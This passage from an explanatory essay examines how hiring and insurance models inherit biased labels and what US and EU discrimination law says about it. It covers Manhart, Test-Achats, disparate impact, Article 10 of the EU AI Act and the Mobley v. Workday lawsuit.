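### What the fair label would have been

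For the firm with 800 hired men and 480 hired women, the choice of method largely determines the answer. The table shows the share of each sex that a model would learn to treat as deserving a job:

| Treatment of the records | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the sex column kept | 80% | 48% |
| Delete the sex column, or equalise rates by reweighing or massaging | 64% | 64% |
| Increase the weight of hired women only | 80% | 80% |
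| Correct the loss, assuming 20% wrongful rejections | 80% | 60% |
| Correct the loss, assuming 40% wrongful rejections | 80% | 80% |

If the panel was prejudiced, the correct rate is 80% for both sexes. If the law kept women out of the training course, the untreated records correctly show who can do the job. A developer can't tell from the records which row of the table is correct, and one who equalises the rates has in effect decided that equal shares of men and women deserved to be hired.

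The researchers who tested these methods could tell which one worked because they had decided beforehand which labels to treat as true. Legast and colleagues used the original exam results, and Isley and colleagues used the officers' scores, which they acknowledged might also be biased. A firm that has only its old hiring decisions has no such labels to compare predictions against.

Better evidence can show whether the panel turned down women who could do the job, but not what counts as a fair label for a woman whom the law kept out of training. The label could record whether she can do the job now, which an employer with a vacancy to fill tomorrow has good reason to want to know. It could also record whether she could have done the job if the law had let her train, which is more useful to a college choosing whom to train. Someone has to choose between these labels before any of these methods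 can be right or wrong.

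## What the law says about inherited and accurate patterns

Discrimination law limits which labels and corrections an employer or insurer may choose. Courts and legislators in the United States and the European Union have had to decide whether people may act on a real difference between groups, and whether it is unlawful to copy past discrimination unintentionally. The leading cases on real differences are two rulings about sex and insurance.

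### Women's pensions in Los Angeles

Women live longer than men on average, so a pension that pays everyone the same monthly amount costs more to provide for the average woman. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power therefore made women pay 14.84% more into its pension fund than comparable men, which reduced their take-home pay. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

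Nobody disputed that women live longer than men on average. But Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, pointed out that Title VII protects "any individual", and that many women die earlier than the average man. Such a woman paid more into the pension plan throughout her career and got nothing extra for it. Stevens wrote that even a "true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" to disqualify someone it does not fit. The test was whether the department would have treated her differently but for her sex.

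The department replied that it couldn't know in advance who would die early, so if women didn't pay more, men would subsidise them. Stevens answered that all group insurance involves such subsidies. Healthy people subsidise the medical care of the less healthy, and unmarried workers subsidise the pensions of married ones. Statisticians could also find differences in life expectancy between races, but Title VII would not let an employer pay people less on that basis. The extra cost of women's pensions was no defence, because Title VII has no exception for cost.

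The subsidy was also fairly small. If everyone had earned the same and each man had paid $100, each woman would have paid $114.84. Charging everyone $102.47 would have raised the same total.

Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented from this part of the ruling. He argued that insurers had used separate tables for men and women since at least 1843, that the tables were statistically valid, and that relying on them was rational because nobody can predict when an individual will die. The majority accepted that the tables were accurate for groups, but did not think this justified charging an individual woman more.

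The ruling still let an employer consider how many women it employed when estimating the total cost of a plan. An employer could also set aside equal contributions for each employee and let each retiree buy the largest pension available on the open market. The Court refused to order refunds, partly because administrators could reasonably have thought it unfair, or even illegal, to make men pay more than their share. Five years later, in *Arizona v. Norris*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1983) applied the same principle to a state that offered its employees pensions from selected insurers, all of whom paid women less per month.

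*Manhart* forbids more than Hellman's principle against compounding injustice does, since women's longer lives are not the result of a wrong done to them. The ruling also makes it risky for an American employer to follow Kleinberg and colleagues' advice to use group membership whenever it improves a prediction. If the employer hires the highest scorers, a woman who loses points for her sex can object that a man with the same record would have scored higher, even if the deduction is accurate for women as a group.

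### Equal insurance prices in the European Union

EU law reached a similar result for private insurance, but for different reasons. A 2004 directive required member states to end differences between men's and women's premiums and benefits in new contracts, but let them keep proportionate differences where sex was a determining factor in the risk and accurate statistics supported this. Belgium used this exemption for life insurance, and the consumer association Test-Achats and two individuals challenged it.

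The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, defended the exemption by arguing that men and women with different levels of risk might not be in comparable situations, so an insurer could treat them differently. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Test-Achats* (2011) that whether situations are comparable depends on the purpose of the law in question. The directive aimed at equal premiums and benefits, so it was already based on treating men and women as comparable. Because an exemption with no end date could defeat that aim indefinitely, the Court declared it invalid from 21 December 2012.

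This reasoning is narrower than Stevens's. The judges held legislators to an aim they had already adopted, and accepted that legislators could introduce equal prices gradually. They did not hold that a true generalisation is always a bad reason. Even so, *Statistics as a basis for discrimination in the insurance business* (Lima Rego, 2014) calls the ruling "a sharp turn" from the traditional view that insurers may use almost any factor that actuarial science supports.

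According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), insurers may still use sex to calculate their reserves or aim their advertising, as long as individual prices don't depend on it. Contracts from before the deadline may keep their old prices, and the ruling does not affect the use of age or disability.

Insurers may also use factors that correlate with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". A motor insurer could charge more for powerful engines even if more men drive such cars, as long as engine power affects claims. This test is harder to apply to a trained model. In the earlier hiring example, experience was a legitimate factor in its own right, but when the model had no sex column, a third of the weight on experience came from what experience revealed about sex.

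The two rulings leave nearly opposite gaps. *Manhart* covers pensions that employers provide, but not those that people buy on the open market. *Test-Achats* covers insurance that people buy for themselves. The Commission considers that the ruling does not affect a separate EU directive, which lets workplace pensions pay men and women different benefits when actuarial calculations justify it.

### When copying is unlawful

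American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. A model that lowers women's scores because they are women does this, and *Manhart* shows that the employer need not be hostile to women. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group, intentionally or not. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for jobs that people without them had done well.

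The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) lists what a plaintiff must show to bring a disparate-impact claim: a significant disparity, the specific practice at issue, and a causal link between them. In race and sex cases, the employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If this defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that the employer refuses to adopt, even though it would meet the employer's needs with less disparity.

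EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

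The firm in the earlier example hired 800 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women with equally good CVs. A model trained on its records might identify women through proxies and reject them all. When the firm has to justify this model, it matters whether the records reflect a prejudiced panel or a training ban. If the panel was prejudiced, the firm can show only that the model agrees with the panel, which is no evidence that the job requires rejecting these women.

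If the law kept women out of training, the firm has a better defence, since the job requires that training. But the firm could still lose, because adding a column for whether each person has the training would both reduce the disparity and improve accuracy.

In both legal systems, copying a panel's prejudice can be unlawful even if it is unintentional, but acting on an accurate pattern that resulted from injustice is often lawful if the job or the business requires it.

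### Measures that treat past decisions as true

A firm that is trying to obey the law can miss inherited discrimination because of the fairness measure it chooses. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call a measure "bias preserving" if a model that reproduces its labels perfectly always passes. Equal opportunity is bias preserving, as the St George's example showed. Demographic parity is "bias transforming", because a model that perfectly reproduces an unequal record fails it.

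Wachter and colleagues begin with the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used in 2020 to replace A-level exams during the pandemic. It adjusted students' grades to match their school's past results. A strong student at a school with weak results could therefore receive a lower grade than they deserved, which disproportionately affected poorer students and those from ethnic minorities. After a public outcry, officials raised grades to match teachers' predictions. Wachter and colleagues note that the algorithm had worked as designed and would have looked reliable if judged by how well it reproduced historical trends.

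Wachter and colleagues argue that EU discrimination law is meant to change the conditions that keep groups unequal (substantive equality), as well as to make people apply the same rules to everyone (formal equality). A fairness measure that uses past labels as the ground truth counts any inequality in those labels as correct. If the resulting decisions put a group at a disadvantage, there is a *prima facie* case of discrimination, and whoever uses the model has to justify the decisions. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend bias-transforming measures.

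One objection is that the label matters more than the measure. If independent assessors regraded the St George's applicants fairly, the equal opportunity measure would reveal the panel's prejudice. But a firm that hired all 500 qualified men and all 300 qualified women after a training ban would fail demographic parity. Wachter and colleagues could reply that failing the measure means only that the firm must justify the gap, which it could do by showing that the job requires the training.

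It is also debatable how much the general aims of EU law require of a particular employer. *Test-Achats* partly supports Wachter and colleagues, because the judges cited the Union's treaty commitment to eliminate inequalities between men and women. But they let the EU legislature decide when to act on it. EU law generally permits employers to take positive action within limits, without requiring it.

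### Training data under the AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for the data used to train "high-risk" systems, which include software that selects job applicants, assesses borrowers or decides university admissions. Developers must state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, which should make them consider how the label differs from the target construct. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. This is especially important when a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as in the simulations of police patrols.

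The requirement for representative data addresses selection bias, and the requirement to avoid errors should catch at least some label bias. Data that accurately records an unjust world can meet both requirements, so only the duty to look for bias could catch it. Recital 67, which helps explain Article 10 but creates no duties itself, states that biases can be inherent in the data, "especially when historical data is being used", and can amplify existing discrimination.

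Neither text defines bias or specifies a fairness measure. For a developer with accurate data, much therefore depends on whether acting on the pattern would count as indirect discrimination, a question the AI Act leaves to other laws.

As of December 2026, Article 10 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for these systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment was published on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for uses such as hiring, credit and education as 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Existing discrimination law applies in the meantime.

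The amendment also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This is useful because auditors often need to know people's ethnicity to find a racial gap, and EU data protection law restricts using such information.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In the United States, disparate impact is still unlawful, but the federal government has retreated from enforcing the rule. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, told its staff to close all disparate-impact investigations. Bloomberg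 Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* adds that guidance on assessing the impact of hiring algorithms was deleted after the EEOC had cited it in the Workday case.

One of the closed investigations concerned allegations by Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, that delivery quotas left no time for toilet breaks and that this was harder on women. She sued the EEOC for dropping her case. A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in November 2025 because she lacked standing to challenge the agency's decision, and suggested she could sue Amazon instead.

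Private lawsuits like that remain possible because an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. But individuals have to pay for their own lawsuits, and they need statistics about other applicants that they rarely have.

Some states and cities have added their own rules. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in effect since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Someone must still prove that the software discriminated. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation.

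### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American test of these rules is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and that every employer rejected him. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that the judge rejected claims that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims proceed.

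Some of the allegations are about inherited patterns. The plaintiffs say that the algorithms behind one Workday tool train only on a company's current employees, and that the tool recommends fewer members of a protected group if it detects that the employer disfavours them. If so, the tool would be learning from decision labels. Workday disputes that its AI trains on employers' workforces. It told the court that this tool only connects employers to other companies' AI, but offered no evidence at the hearing.

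In May 2025, the court gave preliminary permission for people over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have since done so. The permission required only plausible allegations. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed, even for applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also kept a claim that the software can screen out people with disabilities through proxies such as gaps in employment.

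The age claim faces another legal obstacle, Workday's argument that federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants sue for disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have accepted that argument in other cases. Lin disagreed with it, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The plaintiffs have also struggled to get data. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that they could not see Workday's bias tests, because its lawyers had curated the data to give legal advice. The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it.

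In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert had no age data and gave no opinion on causation. It also says that plaintiffs reported the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

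That comparison is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because people join such a lawsuit after employers reject them. A better test would compare success rates among all applicants with the features on and off. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and has not yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

### Corrections as unequal treatment

The law limits how an employer can correct a disparity in its model. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than minority candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for disparate impact if it had used the results.

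Since 1991, Title VII has also barred employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race or sex. If a model's score counts as such a test, an employer could not credit every woman with two extra years of experience, as one of the corrected models in the hiring example did. Adding £3,000 to women's past salaries to undo unequal pay could meet the same objection, even if it made salary a better guide to experience. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so Kleinberg and colleagues' separate cut-off for Black applicants would almost certainly be unlawful at an American college now.

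EU law leaves somewhat more room for preferences that favour an under-represented group. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically promoted women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule that made an exception if reasons specific to a male candidate tilted the balance in his favour.

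The law is less clear about corrections that use group membership only during training, such as reweighing. The finished model applies the same formula to everyone, but the developer gave men's and women's records different weights to change who gets hired. American courts have not settled whether this counts as disparate treatment. Replacing a bad label or dropping a feature unrelated to the job is easier to defend, because an employer can justify those changes without referring to anyone's sex or race.
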